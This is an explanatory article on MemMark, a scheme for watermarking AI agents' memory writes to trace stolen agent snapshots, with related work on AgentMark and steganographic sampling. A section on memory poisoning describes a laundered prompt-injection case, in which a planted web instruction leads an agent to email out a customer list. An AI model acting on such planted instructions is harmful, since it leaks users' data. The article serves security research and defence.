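# Watermarking an AI agent's memory writes to trace stolen copies

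## What is an agent snapshot, and why do its labels not show who made it?

A memory-write watermark is a hidden mark in an AI agent's long-term memory that lets the agent's owner recognise a stolen copy. An agent is a program that gives a large language model a task and the tools to carry it out, such as a browser or a mail account. Many agents keep notes about their users and past work in ordinary files or database records, which anyone with access can copy. Storing a new fact involves small choices that could go either way, and the agent adds the watermark by using a secret key to make them. The owner can later use the same key to test whether notes found elsewhere came from that agent. MemMark, which Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) describe in *MEMMARK*, appears to be the first full method of this kind.

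The case for watermarking agent memory is that the memory is easy to steal and the labels inside it are easy to change.

### How one remark becomes a memory

A language model on its own carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. Other software gives it a form of memory by saving text and later pasting it back into the model's input. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer, is a simple example. According to its documentation, the agent writes plain text files into a folder and has no hidden state beyond them. Lasting facts and decisions go into a file named MEMORY.md, which loads at the start of each session, and running observations go into dated daily notes.

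More complex agents use a memory backend, software that stores, links, updates and retrieves memories. Zhang and colleagues tested MemMark on two such backends, A-MEM and Graphiti.

*A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) models its backend on the Zettelkasten, a card-index method in which each card holds one idea and points to related cards. One of the paper's examples traces a fact from LoCoMo, a collection of long conversations that researchers use to test memory. On 17 November 2023, a speaker named Dave tells his friend Calvin that he has taken up photography and has been shooting the local scenery. A-MEM stores the message with its time and uses the language model to add keywords ("photography", "scenery"), tags ("hobby", "leisure") and a sentence describing the context. An encoder, a small model that gives similar texts similar lists of numbers, then converts the whole note into one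 such list, the vector *e*.

Next the backend looks for relatives. It compares the new note *n* with every older note *j* by the cosine of the angle between their vectors,

$$s_{n,j} = \frac{e_n \cdot e_j}{|e_n|\,|e_j|}$$

and passes the closest few to the language model, which picks the ones that deserve a link. The model may also rewrite the description, keywords and tags of those neighbours in the light of the new note. The rewritten note replaces the old one. According to *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026), the released A-MEM code does all this in two model calls per memory, one to build the note and one to handle links and rewrites together.

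Later somebody asks which hobby Dave picked up in October 2023. A-MEM encodes the question, ranks the stored notes by the same cosine score and gives the best matches to the model, which correctly answers "photography". The stored message doesn't mention October, so the model relied partly on a mid-November timestamp and a "hobby" tag, neither of which was part of what Dave said.

Dave's words and the time are fixed, but the model could have written the added parts differently. It could have phrased the description in several ways or linked a different neighbour, and the note would have been about as useful. MemMark hides its mark in choices like these.

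Graphiti, from the company Zep, stores memories in a graph instead of as a collection of notes. According to the paper *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025), Graphiti first saves the whole raw message as an "episode", then extracts entities (people, things, places) and the facts that connect them. Dave's message would yield an entity for Dave, one for photography and an edge between them recording the new hobby. To avoid creating a second Dave, Graphiti searches the existing entities by similarity and by keyword, then uses a language model to check whether any candidate is the same person.

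Graphiti stores facts with dates. Zep's *Graphiti*, the project's documentation, gives the example "Kendra loves Adidas shoes (as of March 2026)". Each fact has four timestamps. Two record when it began and ceased to be true in the world, and two record when the system added and retired it. Suppose the graph holds the fact that Dave enjoys photography, and he gives it up the next spring. A language model compares the new fact with related old ones and identifies the contradiction. Graphiti then sets the old fact's end date to the new one's start date, without deleting anything. Every fact also links to the episode it came from. When a question arrives, Graphiti searches the graph, reorders the results and gives the model a list of facts with their date ranges.

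A-MEM overwrites a note's descriptive fields as it learns, while Graphiti accumulates a dated history with sources attached. In an ownership dispute, that history is hardly better evidence than A-MEM's notes if the thief can edit the database.

### What a copy holds and what stays behind

An agent snapshot is a copy of an agent's stored state, mainly its long-term memory and settings, at one moment. An OpenClaw snapshot is a folder of text files, and a Graphiti snapshot is the contents of a database.

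The snapshot usually leaves out the language model. Graphiti's code takes the model and the database as separate components. It calls OpenAI's models over the network by default, but a user can switch to Google's or to a model running locally. Somebody who copies the database therefore gets the memories without any model weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model), so the copy would not include a watermark in the original model's weights. They can also connect a different model to the memories. Xu and colleagues ran A-MEM with six models, two of them with only about a billion parameters.

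A copied snapshot also tends to lack the record of how its contents were written. Zhang and colleagues assume that the prompts, tool calls, write requests and server logs may be missing, incomplete or controlled by whoever holds the copy. In their hardest case, the verifier has only the final snapshot from the agent's past.

Thieves have already taken files of this kind. In February 2026 Hudson Rock, a cybersecurity company, reported an infection in which an infostealer (malware that copies passwords and other valuables off a machine) took a victim's OpenClaw files:

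- openclaw.json, with the user's email address, the path to the agent's folder and a token for connecting to the agent
- device.json, with the device's public and private cryptographic keys, which OpenClaw uses to pair devices and sign messages
- soul.md, with the agent's principles and limits
- AGENTS.md and MEMORY.md, which Hudson Rock describes as memory files and expects to contain logs of the user's daily life

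The malware ran a broad file-grabbing routine that looked for certain file types and folder names, and OpenClaw's folder happened to match. Alon Gal, Hudson Rock's chief technology officer, told The Hacker News (2026) that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf infostealer in circulation since 2018.

Hudson Rock predicted that criminals would soon write modules aimed at agents, and this has partly come true. *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, October 2026) reports a finding by the security firm Symantec that new versions of the Aoki infostealer deliberately look for files belonging to Claude, Codex, Cursor, Gemini and other coding assistants. These versions target login tokens and keys, which a thief can sell or use directly, rather than memory notes. Hudson Rock's report describes what an attacker could do with the OpenClaw files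 but does not report that anyone ran the copied agent. Agent files have been copied, but a trade in stolen agents is still a forecast. Such a trade would take little technical effort, because the memories are plain text and the model is replaceable.

The most important detail of the OpenClaw case for tracing is that the thief took the private key along with the memory. The thief would also have had any proof of ownership that depended on that key.

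### Why the labels fail

If the owner later obtains a copy of the memory of an agent that seems to know too much, the natural first step is to look for a name in it.

An owner field is a line of text, so a thief can replace the name or delete the line. Version histories don't prove ownership either. A-MEM can keep a log of how its notes evolved, and Graphiti keeps its retired facts with all their dates. Faking such a history from nothing would be laborious, but the stolen copy already contains a complete and consistent one, so the thief only needs to change the parts that identify the owner. The thief can also alter source tags. Graphiti links each fact to the message it came from, but a thief can edit both so that they still match.

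Zhang and colleagues call this a "circular failure mode" because the disputed memory and the fields that certify it are in the same untrusted file. If two people each produce a snapshot with their own name throughout, the labels can't show which came first.

A record kept elsewhere, such as a dated backup with a third party or a log the thief never reached, could settle who made the snapshot. Zhang and colleagues present their method as a fallback for when such records are lost, withheld or suspect. This seems right, since an owner with good outside logs has much less need of a watermark.

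An owner can sign the labels with a digital signature, which is a value computed from a document with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one character of the document has changed. A thief therefore can't alter the name on a signed ownership record undetected. But the thief can delete the record, write a new one and sign that with a fresh key. A thief who has also taken the owner's private key, as in the OpenClaw case, can sign as the owner.

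Zhang and colleagues ran a version of their system with signed records and no hidden mark, and recovered none of the owner's identifier from the snapshot. This was expected, because that version never embedded an identifier. The test does make clear that a signature can authenticate a writer who cooperates but leaves no trace in the memories themselves.

### How an agent can spoil its own labels

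Labels can also be wrong without any theft. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) studies attackers who plant text for an agent to remember. In one example, the agent reads a web page that says to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up, and it saves a summary of the page. Weeks later, the user asks about backups. The agent recalls what now looks like its own harmless note and sends the list. Louck calls this laundering, because the agent's summary removed the sign that the instruction came from a stranger.

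Louck measured how often laundering works on eight models. A defence that traces each note back to whatever it was derived from blocked every direct attack, but 47% of laundered attacks still succeeded, averaged over three ways of laundering. In a smaller test on three models, summarising alone got 78% of attacks past a defence of this type. With a defence that scores notes by how trustworthy their content looks, 68% of laundered attacks succeeded, which was no better than having no defence.

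Louck's remedy fixes each item's origin when the item is written, based on the channel it arrived through, and treats anything derived from an untrusted item as untrusted too. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against it. The guarantee holds only if a trusted monitor sets the origin labels and the adversary cannot forge them. Louck's adversary feeds text to the agent from outside, but a thief with a snapshot can edit the file directly, including any origin labels stored in it.

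Louck's labels also have a different purpose, which is to distinguish entries from the user, a trusted tool, the agent and an untrusted outside source. Every agent's memory contains entries from several of these sources, so even perfectly accurate labels would not show whose agent wrote the entries.

### What a watermark needs

A watermark puts the evidence into the content, so a thief cannot simply cut it out and leave the rest untouched. In MemMark, the evidence is the pattern of choices behind the stored memories. To read that pattern, a verifier also needs supporting data saved beside the memories. Anyone can see which notes the agent linked, but only someone with the owner's secret watermark key can tell that the links follow a rule. The key must be kept outside the agent's folder, as the OpenClaw theft shows.

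The rule comes from a pseudorandom function, which takes the key and some input and returns a number. The same key and input always give the same number, but it looks random to anyone without the key. MemMark uses the circumstances of each write as the input and uses the resulting number to select among the acceptable options. The owner can repeat the calculation months later and check whether the stored choice matches.

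MemMark also uses hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. Anyone can compute a hash without a secret, but finding two different inputs with the same hash is infeasible in practice. MemMark hashes the details of each choice and signs a summary of each session's hashes, so that later edits to the supporting data can be detected.

The payload is the string of bits that the mark spells out. MemMark's is 40 bits long, enough for about 1.1 trillion different identifiers.

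Detection tests whether a snapshot carries a mark made with a particular key, while attribution reads the mark's 40-bit payload to find out whose snapshot it is. The two are nearly the same for one person with one key. But if a company runs agents for thousands of customers under a single key, detection would show only that the snapshot came from its service, and the payload would identify the customer. Neither identifies the thief. Attribution also needs more data, because detection can combine weak evidence from every write in the store, whereas attribution has to recover each bit of the payload. A young agent with few memories may therefore carry a mark that is detectable but too short to identify the customer.

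## Where in a memory write can a mark be placed?

A choice between acceptable options, such as how to describe Dave's note, can carry information. If two descriptions are equally good, storing one can stand for a 0 and storing the other for a 1, and in both cases anyone who opens the note sees an ordinary description. In practice the options are rarely equally likely, so MemMark uses a sampling rule that accounts for how likely each one was.

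In 1999, Christian Collberg and Clark Thomborson proposed a similar software watermark, which appears only while the program is running. Given a secret input, the program builds a set of records that point to one another, and the pattern of pointers encodes a number. MemMark also encodes information in which items point to which, but it uses links the agent would have made anyway instead of adding a structure for the purpose, as they did.

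Researchers later marked mobile agents, programs that travelled between computers with their code and data, for example to negotiate prices. *Security of mobile agents*, by Zwierko and Kotulski, describes a method in which the owner puts a mark into the agent's code or input data, and the mark carries over into the results. If the mark has changed when the agent returns, the owner knows that one of the host computers tampered with it. A variant gives each host a different mark, so the owner can tell which host was responsible. Dishonest hosts can find these marks by comparing their copies of the code. They learn much less by comparing marked input data, because the data usually differ from host to host anyway. MemMark should benefit in the same way, since two agents' memories differ for many reasons unrelated to the mark. However, MemMark is meant to recognise a copy that somebody else has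 kept, whereas the mobile-agent schemes checked an agent that came back.

### The three carriers

Zhang and colleagues place marks in three types of write decision, which they call carriers: which existing item to update, which item to link, and which wording to store.

In A-MEM, an update decision concerns a note. If the store has one note about Dave's weekend walks and another about how he relaxes after work, the news that he has taken up photography would justify revising the description of either one. In Graphiti, the decision concerns a fact. Suppose the graph holds two overlapping facts, that Dave enjoys photography and that photography is Dave's hobby. Dave then remarks that it is still his favourite pastime. Graphiti looks for duplicates only among facts that connect the same two entities, and both of these do. Rasmussen and colleagues show that its prompt also allows facts to count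 as duplicates without being identical, so the model could reasonably merge the new remark into either fact.

For links, the options in A-MEM are keyword clusters, which are groups of notes on related subjects. Xu and colleagues' example store also contains a July 2023 message from Calvin about trying new genres and adding electronic elements to his songs. A-MEM tagged it "creativity" and "self-improvement". Dave's photography note could join Calvin's as another creative pursuit, or join a group of notes about leisure. In Graphiti, the choice is which entity a new piece of information attaches to. If Dave mentions his pictures of an old bridge, the remark could attach to photography or to the bridge.

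In A-MEM, the wording carrier is the note's description. A-MEM's prompt specifies one sentence covering the topic, the main points and the intended audience, which can be worded in many ways. The stored description of Dave's note begins with his "new hobby of photography" and goes on to the local scenery, but it could as easily have started with the scenery. In Graphiti, the carrier is the short label on a fact. Zep's *adding fact triples* gives the example of a fact labeled "LIKES" with the text "Bob likes bananas". The label "ENJOYS" would work just as well, and the text would stay the same.

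The wording is the part of a memory write that can be varied most freely. However, changing the description in an A-MEM note slightly changes the note's vector, and so affects which questions retrieve the note and which later notes count as its neighbours.

The other two carriers can involve real mistakes. Zep's *How Graph Creation Works* discusses a message that mentions "Sarah" when the graph may already contain "Sarah Brown". If the identity is unclear, Zep would rather keep two entities than merge them. Both options are plausible, but keeping two is much safer because a wrong merge is hard to undo, while a search will often find both entities anyway. Updates in Graphiti carry a similar risk when a new fact contradicts an old one, because retiring the wrong fact would put a false end date on something that is still true.

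Zhang and colleagues require the candidates for a decision to be semantically equivalent. The mathematics of the watermark can't enforce this, so whoever builds the candidate set has to ensure it.

### Getting the model to show its alternatives

A backend normally requests one answer from the language model and stores it, so the model never outputs the alternatives. MemMark intercepts the call and extends the prompt to request several plausible answers, four by default, each with a weight indicating the strength of the model's preference.

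For the description of Dave's note, the model might return four sentences with weights of 75, 15, 7 and 3. MemMark divides each weight by the total to get a probability, uses the secret key to select one sentence, and passes only that sentence to the backend. The backend stores it exactly as it would an ordinary answer. MemMark records the full candidate set for the verifier, but the rejected sentences never become memories.

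Three functions, which together form an adapter, connect MemMark to a particular backend:

- `enumerate_candidates` takes the current memory, the new event and the type of carrier, and returns the candidate set. For a Graphiti label, this might be "LIKES", "ENJOYS", "IS_FOND_OF" and "PREFERS".
- `score_candidates` takes those candidates and the context of the decision, and returns a probability for each.
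- `apply_selected` takes the current memory and the chosen candidate, and writes the change through the backend's usual code.

The adapter is the only part of MemMark that depends on the backend. The code that uses the key works on a list of options with probabilities, whether the options are notes, entities or labels. To watermark a third backend, a developer would only need to write the adapter's three functions.

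*AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) had already used self-reported probabilities in a behavioural watermark, which marks an agent's choices of action. The agent gives a probability for each action it could take next, and a keyed sampler picks one. Like MemMark, this method works with a commercial model that the developer can reach only over the network, because it needs neither the model's weights nor access to how the model picks individual words.

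Memory writes are harder to mark than actions in one respect. An AgentMark agent receives a fixed list of permitted actions, but a model writing a description for MemMark has to generate the options as well as assign their weights. If it can produce only two good sentences, it may add two poor ones to fill the list. Any candidate with a weight above zero will sometimes be selected, so a wrong merge with a weight of 5% would go into memory about one time in twenty.

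Zhang and colleagues had the model list candidates at a temperature of 0.7 and score them at a temperature of 0. Temperature controls how much a model's answers vary, so these settings encourage some variety in the candidates while keeping the scores as steady as possible. Zhang and colleagues treat the scores as an estimate because the model reports them itself, and they may not match how often it would have given each answer without being prompted for a list. MemMark's guarantee that the odds stay unchanged applies to the reported weights.

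### How much one decision can hold

The space for a mark depends on how open the choice is. The usual measure is entropy, which for candidates with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$ is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

bits. Two equally likely options give 1 bit, the same as a coin toss. Four equally likely options give 2 bits, which is the most that a set of four can provide. The four sentences about Dave, with probabilities of 0.75, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03, give about 1.14 bits.

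If one option has a probability of 1, the entropy is zero and the decision can't carry any of the mark, because every key would lead to the same stored result. This happens with the first note in an empty store, which has no older note to link to. A nearly certain choice can carry only a little of the mark. With one candidate at 97% and three at 1% each, the entropy is only 0.24 bits. An owner could force more of the mark into such a decision only by making the agent store unlikely answers more often, and many of those would be wrong.

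AgentMark's capacity varied with the type of task. Huang and colleagues embedded about 1.2 to 1.3 bits per step in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, but only 0.49 bits per step in ToolBench, where an agent picks software tools to answer a request. They note that capacity falls when one option dominates, and a request often has one obviously suitable tool. A ToolBench task carried 4.93 bits on average, so a 40-bit identifier would need about eight tasks. A memory store has an advantage because it keeps the results of many tasks and conversations in one place.

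For MemMark, Zhang and colleagues measured entropy with three language models on each of the two backends. Across those six settings, update decisions averaged 1.16 bits, link decisions 1.14 and wording decisions 1.26. The carriers held unequal parts of the payload despite their similar entropy. The table compares the averages with results from one setting, A-MEM running on the model Qwen3.6-flash.

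| Carrier | Mean entropy, all six settings | Share of decisions, A-MEM with Qwen | Share of payload, A-MEM with Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update target | 1.16 bits | 28% | 10% |
| Link target | 1.14 bits | 17% | 25% |
| Wording | 1.26 bits | 55% | 65% |

Wording held most of the payload largely because A-MEM made so many wording decisions. Update decisions held less than half as much of the payload as link decisions, even though they were more common. If the shares of decisions and of payload come from comparable runs, a typical update decision carried about a quarter as much as a typical link decision, possibly because Qwen usually gave one option most of the probability when choosing which note to revise.

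How the payload is divided also depends on the model. With GLM-5 on the same backend, update decisions held 28% of the payload, link decisions 32% and wording 40%. In Graphiti, wording held between 49% and 75%, depending on the model. A Graphiti owner therefore relies heavily on fact labels, which are only a word or two long and which a thief could rewrite without changing the facts.

Entropy is an upper limit on how many bits a decision can carry, and MemMark embedded far less. Zhang and colleagues divided the number of recovered payload bits by the number of decisions that could have carried them. For A-MEM with Qwen at the default settings, the result was 0.0478 bits per decision, roughly a twenty-fifth of the average entropy. At that rate, a 40-bit payload takes about 840 decisions, compared with about 35 if every decision carried its full entropy.

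Some of this gap may come from the way Zhang and colleagues calculated the rate. In a separate test, the same model and backend made 845 decisions of these three types, so 40 bits works out to 0.047 bits per decision. The rate could therefore be low because MemMark had only 40 bits to embed, even if there was room for more. But this can't easily explain why the rate changed with the settings. It fell to 0.0312 when the model listed two candidates and rose to 0.0619 when it listed eight. It also rose from 0.0415 to 0.0526 when the temperature for listing candidates was raised from 0.5 to 1.0. We would expect these changes if the openness of the choices were limiting the rate.

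The sampler alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large, since AgentMark used a related sampler and embedded more than a bit per step in ALFWorld. Until someone measures the minimum number of decisions MemMark needs for a complete payload, an owner would be wise to plan for hundreds rather than 35.

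## How can a secret key steer choices without changing their odds?

The simplest way to hide a bit in a memory write, storing the top-ranked candidate for a 0 and the second-ranked for a 1, would change the candidates' odds. With the four descriptions of Dave's note, the second would be stored about half the time, although the model gave it a probability of only 15%. Anyone who compared the memory with an unmarked agent's might notice the extra second-ranked choices.

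MemMark instead uses distribution-preserving sampling. It uses a secret key to choose among the options, but to anyone without the key, each option still appears with its original probability. The technique comes from steganography, the practice of hiding messages in ordinary-looking content.

### Points on a circle

Zhang and colleagues first turn the probabilities into whole numbers. They pick a total $N$ and give candidate $i$ a share $n_i$, so that $n_i/N = p_i$. The total can be pictured as $N$ points around a circle, numbered from 0 to $N-1$. Each candidate has $n_i$ neighbouring points, which form its interval $I_i$.

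Two numbers then settle the choice. The first is $x$, a point on the circle that represents the payload. The second is a shift $s$, which MemMark computes from the watermark key $K$ and the context of the decision with a pseudorandom function:

$$s = \mathrm{PRF}(K, \mathrm{ctx}) \bmod N$$

MemMark starts at $x$, moves $s$ points around the circle and stores the candidate whose interval contains the landing point, $(x+s) \bmod N$.

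Suppose candidates A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $N = 10$. Points 0 to 4 map to A, 5 to 7 to B, and 8 and 9 to C. If $x = 6$ and $s = 7$, the sum is 13, which wraps around to 3, so MemMark stores A.

The owner can later use the key to recompute the shift of 7. Since the stored candidate is A, $x + 7$ must have landed on one of the points 0 to 4, so $x$ must be 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7. That cuts ten possibilities to five, which is worth one bit. Had the stored candidate been B, three possibilities would remain, worth $\log_2(10/3) \approx 1.74$ bits. C would leave two, worth 2.32 bits. On average, a decision with these odds gives the owner

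$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 1.74 + 0.2 \times 2.32 \approx 1.49 \text{ bits}$$

Choosing a candidate whose probability is $p$ leaves a fraction $p$ of the points possible, so it reveals $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. The average of this quantity is the entropy of the choice.

The proof that the odds survive is short. Over random keys, $s$ is equally likely to take any of its $N$ values. For a given $x$, exactly one shift leads to each landing point, so every landing point is equally likely too, whatever the payload. Candidate $i$ owns $n_i$ of the $N$ points, and therefore

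$$\Pr[\text{candidate } i] = \frac{n_i}{N} = p_i$$

With $x = 6$, for example, the five shifts from 4 to 8 lead to A, shifts 9, 0 and 1 lead to B, and shifts 2 and 3 lead to C.

The claim that the odds don't change needs two small qualifications. First, a pseudorandom function only imitates randomness, so strictly speaking the claim is only that no feasible computation could detect a difference without the key. Second, the odds have to be rounded. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) gives the example of an option with a probability of 0.65 on a scale of 65,536 points. It can't be assigned exactly 65% of the points, so a simple scheme would choose it very slightly too often. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the rounded odds as the official ones and saving them for the verifier.

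### Spreading a payload over many decisions

A 40-bit payload needs many decisions, and the proof above covers only one, with $x$ given. Reusing the same $x$ and circle with a fresh shift for each decision preserves the odds, but the decisions soon reveal very little. After the first decision in the example, the owner knows that $x$ is between 3 and 7. A second decision with the same odds can split those five possibilities, but for some shifts all five land in A's interval and the owner learns nothing. Averaged over the ten shifts, the second decision yields 0.97 bits instead of 1.49. Later decisions yield even less, because a short run of points seldom crosses a boundary.

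Yan and Murawaki solved this problem for messages hidden in text, where each word or word fragment the language model chooses carries information. Their method lays out each new set of intervals over only the range that is still possible, and applies the keyed rotation within that range. Each choice then multiplies the length of the range by $p$, the probability of the chosen option. An $n$-bit message takes about $n/H$ choices, where $H$ is the average entropy per choice. When they hid 128-bit messages in text from the small model GPT-2, they used 99.98% of the available entropy.

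This efficiency has a drawback for agent memory. The decoder has to retrace every narrowing and rotation, so a missing step would normally make the whole message unreadable. Memory stores often lose and rewrite records, so an owner would give up some capacity for a code that tolerates gaps.

### How AgentMark sorts the odds into bins

Huang and colleagues designed AgentMark for logs with missing steps. Zhang and colleagues credit AgentMark for the argument behind their own proof, but AgentMark-F, the version that Huang and colleagues built and tested, arranges the odds differently. It follows the framework in Liao, Yang and colleagues' *A Framework for Designing Provably Secure Steganography* (2025), which is to regroup the probabilities into bins, pick a bin, and hide bits in the choice within that bin.

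The regrouping is easiest to see on a bar chart of the odds, sorted from tallest to shortest and cut into horizontal slices. Suppose the bars are 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. The bottom slice is 0.2 high and covers all three candidates, the next is 0.1 high and covers A and B, and the top slice is 0.2 high and covers only A. Each slice becomes a bin, and the chance of picking that bin is the slice's total area.

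| Bin | Chance of picking the bin | Share to A | Share to B | Share to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

In general, if $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge \dots \ge p_n$ and $p_{n+1} = 0$, bin $k$ holds the top $k$ candidates and has weight $q_k = k(p_k - p_{k+1})$. Every candidate in a bin is equally likely, so candidate $i$ has a total probability of

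$$\sum_{k=i}^{n} \frac{q_k}{k} = \sum_{k=i}^{n} (p_k - p_{k+1}) = p_i$$

The key alone picks the bin. The choice within the bin encodes the payload, using a method Huang and colleagues call cyclic-shift coding. In a bin of two, the first position stands for 0 and the second for 1, and a keyed rotation then shifts the selection. In a bin of three, the positions stand for 0, 10 and 11, and a rotation again follows. A bin of one carries no payload because there is no choice to make.

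A random payload starts with 0 half the time, so a bin of three carries 1.5 bits on average. The formula in Huang and colleagues' paper gives 1.67 bits because it treats the three codes as equally common, but a choice among three options can carry at most 1.58 bits. With the corrected figure, the example carries $0.2 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 1.5 = 1.1$ bits, or 74% of its entropy. The remaining entropy is in the choice of bin.

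The measured rates are similar. When DeepSeek-Chat performed ALFWorld's household tasks, the steps that carried payload held 60% to 76% of their entropy, depending on the type of task.

### Recovering the payload when steps are missing

AgentMark tolerates gaps because it spreads the payload's information across the hidden bits. For each hidden bit, the key and the context select a random subset of the payload's bits, and the hidden bit records whether that subset contains an odd or even number of 1s. If the payload is 101, for example, one step might record that the first two bits contain an odd number of 1s, another that the last two do, and a third that the first bit is 1. The verifier can then work out that the second bit is 0 and the third is 1.

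This is random linear coding. Each surviving bit gives one linear equation, and the verifier needs $L$ independent equations to solve for an $L$-bit payload. With $L + k$ random equations, the chance that fewer than $L$ are independent is at most $2^{-k}$. The verifier can therefore recover a 40-bit payload from 50 surviving bits more than 99.9% of the time, whichever steps the bits came from.

Huang and colleagues tested this by deleting random steps from ToolBench logs that carried an 8-bit payload. Random linear coding survived substantially more deletion than repeating the payload, and pooling the logs of several tasks helped further.

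The extra equations also guard against false positives. AgentMark's verifier accepts a log if some payload satisfies all the equations at once. With few equations, that happens easily by chance. Huang and colleagues simulated unmarked logs with a 128-bit payload length, running 1,000 trials for each number of extra equations:

| Extra equations | Unmarked logs accepted |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60.6% |
| 2 | 22.7% |
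| 4 | 7.0% |
| 6 | 1.1% |
| 8 | 0.4% |
| 14 or more | 0% |

Checking marked logs with the wrong key gave nearly the same rates. In theory, each extra equation halves the chance of a false match. With 14 extra equations, the expected rate is about one in 16,000, so 1,000 trials would usually give the zero in the last row even though false matches remain possible. A company that scans millions of files would want around 30 extra equations, for a rate of about one in a billion. The simulation used random bits instead of real unmarked agents' actions, which might be less random.

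### What happens when the odds do change

To test whether preserving the odds matters in practice, Huang and colleagues compared AgentMark-F with a red-green watermark, which deliberately biases the agent. At each step, the red-green watermark uses the key to label half of the possible actions green and multiplies their weight by about 7.4. If C were the only green option in the example above, its probability would rise from 20% to 65%. A verifier then checks whether the agent chose green actions more than half the time. In these tests, the agent chose them 67% to 72% of the time, which reveals a mark but doesn't provide an identifier.

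The table gives the share of tasks that DeepSeek-Chat completed.

| Test | No watermark | AgentMark-F | Red-green | AgentMark-F bits per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, standard tasks | 89.5% | 89.3% | 78.8% | 25.5 |
| ALFWorld, different mix of tasks | 96.8% | 97.5% | 94.5% | 28.4 |
| ToolBench | 59.9% | 59.7% | 58.5% | 4.9 |

AgentMark-F stayed within a point of the unmarked agent in all three. On the standard ALFWorld tasks, the red-green agent also needed more steps for the tasks it finished, averaging 26.1 compared with 19.7.

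But the 10.7-point drop for red-green is probably too large. Huang and colleagues also report results for six standard task types, and no single weighting of those types produces both 89.5% for the unmarked agent and 78.8% for the red-green one. A plain average of the six gives 91.0% and 87.8%, a drop of about three points. Most of that drop came from the hardest type, finding and placing two objects, where success fell from 78.5% to 60.6%. That fits the reason for avoiding bias, since a long task gives the agent more chances to make a mistake.

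With a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, AgentMark-F's success rate was 2.8 points lower than the unmarked agent's on standard ALFWorld tasks, 1.1 points higher on the other ALFWorld set and 0.2 points higher on ToolBench. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

### Stated odds and actual choices

Both methods preserve only the odds that the model reports, and its actual choices probably differ from those odds. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, told six recent models to pick one of two letters with a stated probability, from 1% to 99%. None of them did so reliably without a source of random numbers. In a separate game with reasoning switched on, Gemma 4 chose the first of two listed moves in all 1,440 replies, though it had no reason to prefer either. Access to a random-number tool brought the models' choices much closer to the prescribed odds. These results support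 MemMark's use of a sampler outside the model to make the selection. But they also suggest that a model that gives Dave's four descriptions weights of 75, 15, 7 and 3 might write the first one nearly every time if the backend simply prompted it for a description, whereas MemMark would store one of the other three a quarter of the time.

Other comparisons also show that a model's stated probabilities can differ from its choices. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports a test in which a model either named one travel destination at a time, over hundreds of calls, or gave probabilities for the whole list. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions was between 0.61 and 0.64, so they had little in common. This measure is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1 (or 0.69 with natural logarithms). *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) likewise found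 that stated probabilities differed from those implied by a model's choices, and produced a markedly different demand curve. In *Speak vs. Know* (2026), the probabilities that a model assigned internally to its possible answers matched its behaviour but were concentrated on a few options, while its stated percentages didn't necessarily match its behaviour.

None of these tests involved memory writes, and it is much easier to assign odds to four sentences than to 300 airports. Still, any error in the stated odds is likely to make them too spread out. MemMark's entropy figures would then overestimate how uncertain the backend's choice was, and some of the apparent room for a watermark would come from answers the backend would almost never have stored.

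Huang and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that AgentMark-F's success rate, which was almost the same as the unmarked agent's, is indirect evidence that the stated odds reflect the model's real tendencies. This evidence is weak because two agents can succeed equally often while making different choices. Their unmarked agent also had to state probabilities. When they removed that requirement, success on the standard ALFWorld tasks fell from 89.5% to 83.1%, perhaps because listing the options makes the model think harder. Asking for odds can therefore change what an agent does. Zhang and colleagues found that MemMark barely affected answer quality, but this also doesn't establish whether the stated odds match the model's real tendencies. A direct test would run an unmodified backend many times on the same event and compare the weights it reported with how often it stored each answer.

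### Why every decision needs its own context

The proof averages over random keys, but an owner has only one key. The key, context, odds and payload point together determine MemMark's choice. If the shift for Dave's note lands on the description with a 3% weight, repeating the same write will give that description every time. The odds hold in practice because the shifts for different contexts look like independent random draws. Over thousands of writes, candidates with a 3% weight should be chosen about 3% of the time.

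The choices are no longer independent if contexts repeat. Suppose two decisions have odds of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and share both a context and a payload point. They will always come out the same, whereas two independent draws would agree only $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 38\%$ of the time. Each choice looks normal by itself, but someone without the key could notice the repetition.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* that a watermark that reuses the same key and context can't both preserve the odds across repeated outputs and leave a detectable signal. Their analysis includes sampling by intervals, which MemMark uses.

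It is better to keep one secret key and vary the context than to give every session a new key. New keys would also avoid repeats, but the verifier would have to try them all. If one key has a false-positive rate of $p$, trying $M$ keys gives a rate of $1 - (1-p)^M$. With a rate of one in a thousand and a thousand keys, an innocent file would match at least one key 63% of the time.

AgentMark shows how easily contexts can repeat. Huang and colleagues' general design allows the context to include the step number, which would keep steps within a task distinct. But in their social media simulations, the context was only the agent's last three actions. The Twitter-like platform had six possible actions, so there were just 216 possible contexts of this length. An agent that likes four posts in a row has the context "like, like, like" twice and reuses the same random numbers. The simulated agents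 took only ten steps each, but an agent that runs for months would repeat contexts constantly.

MemMark's context contains the current round number, the dialogue's identifiers, a hash of the prompt and the previous decision's commitment, which is a hash of that decision's details. Two writes with identical prompts therefore get different shifts. Contexts could repeat if the owner restored an old backup and fed it exactly the same conversation, and the agent would then make the same choices again.

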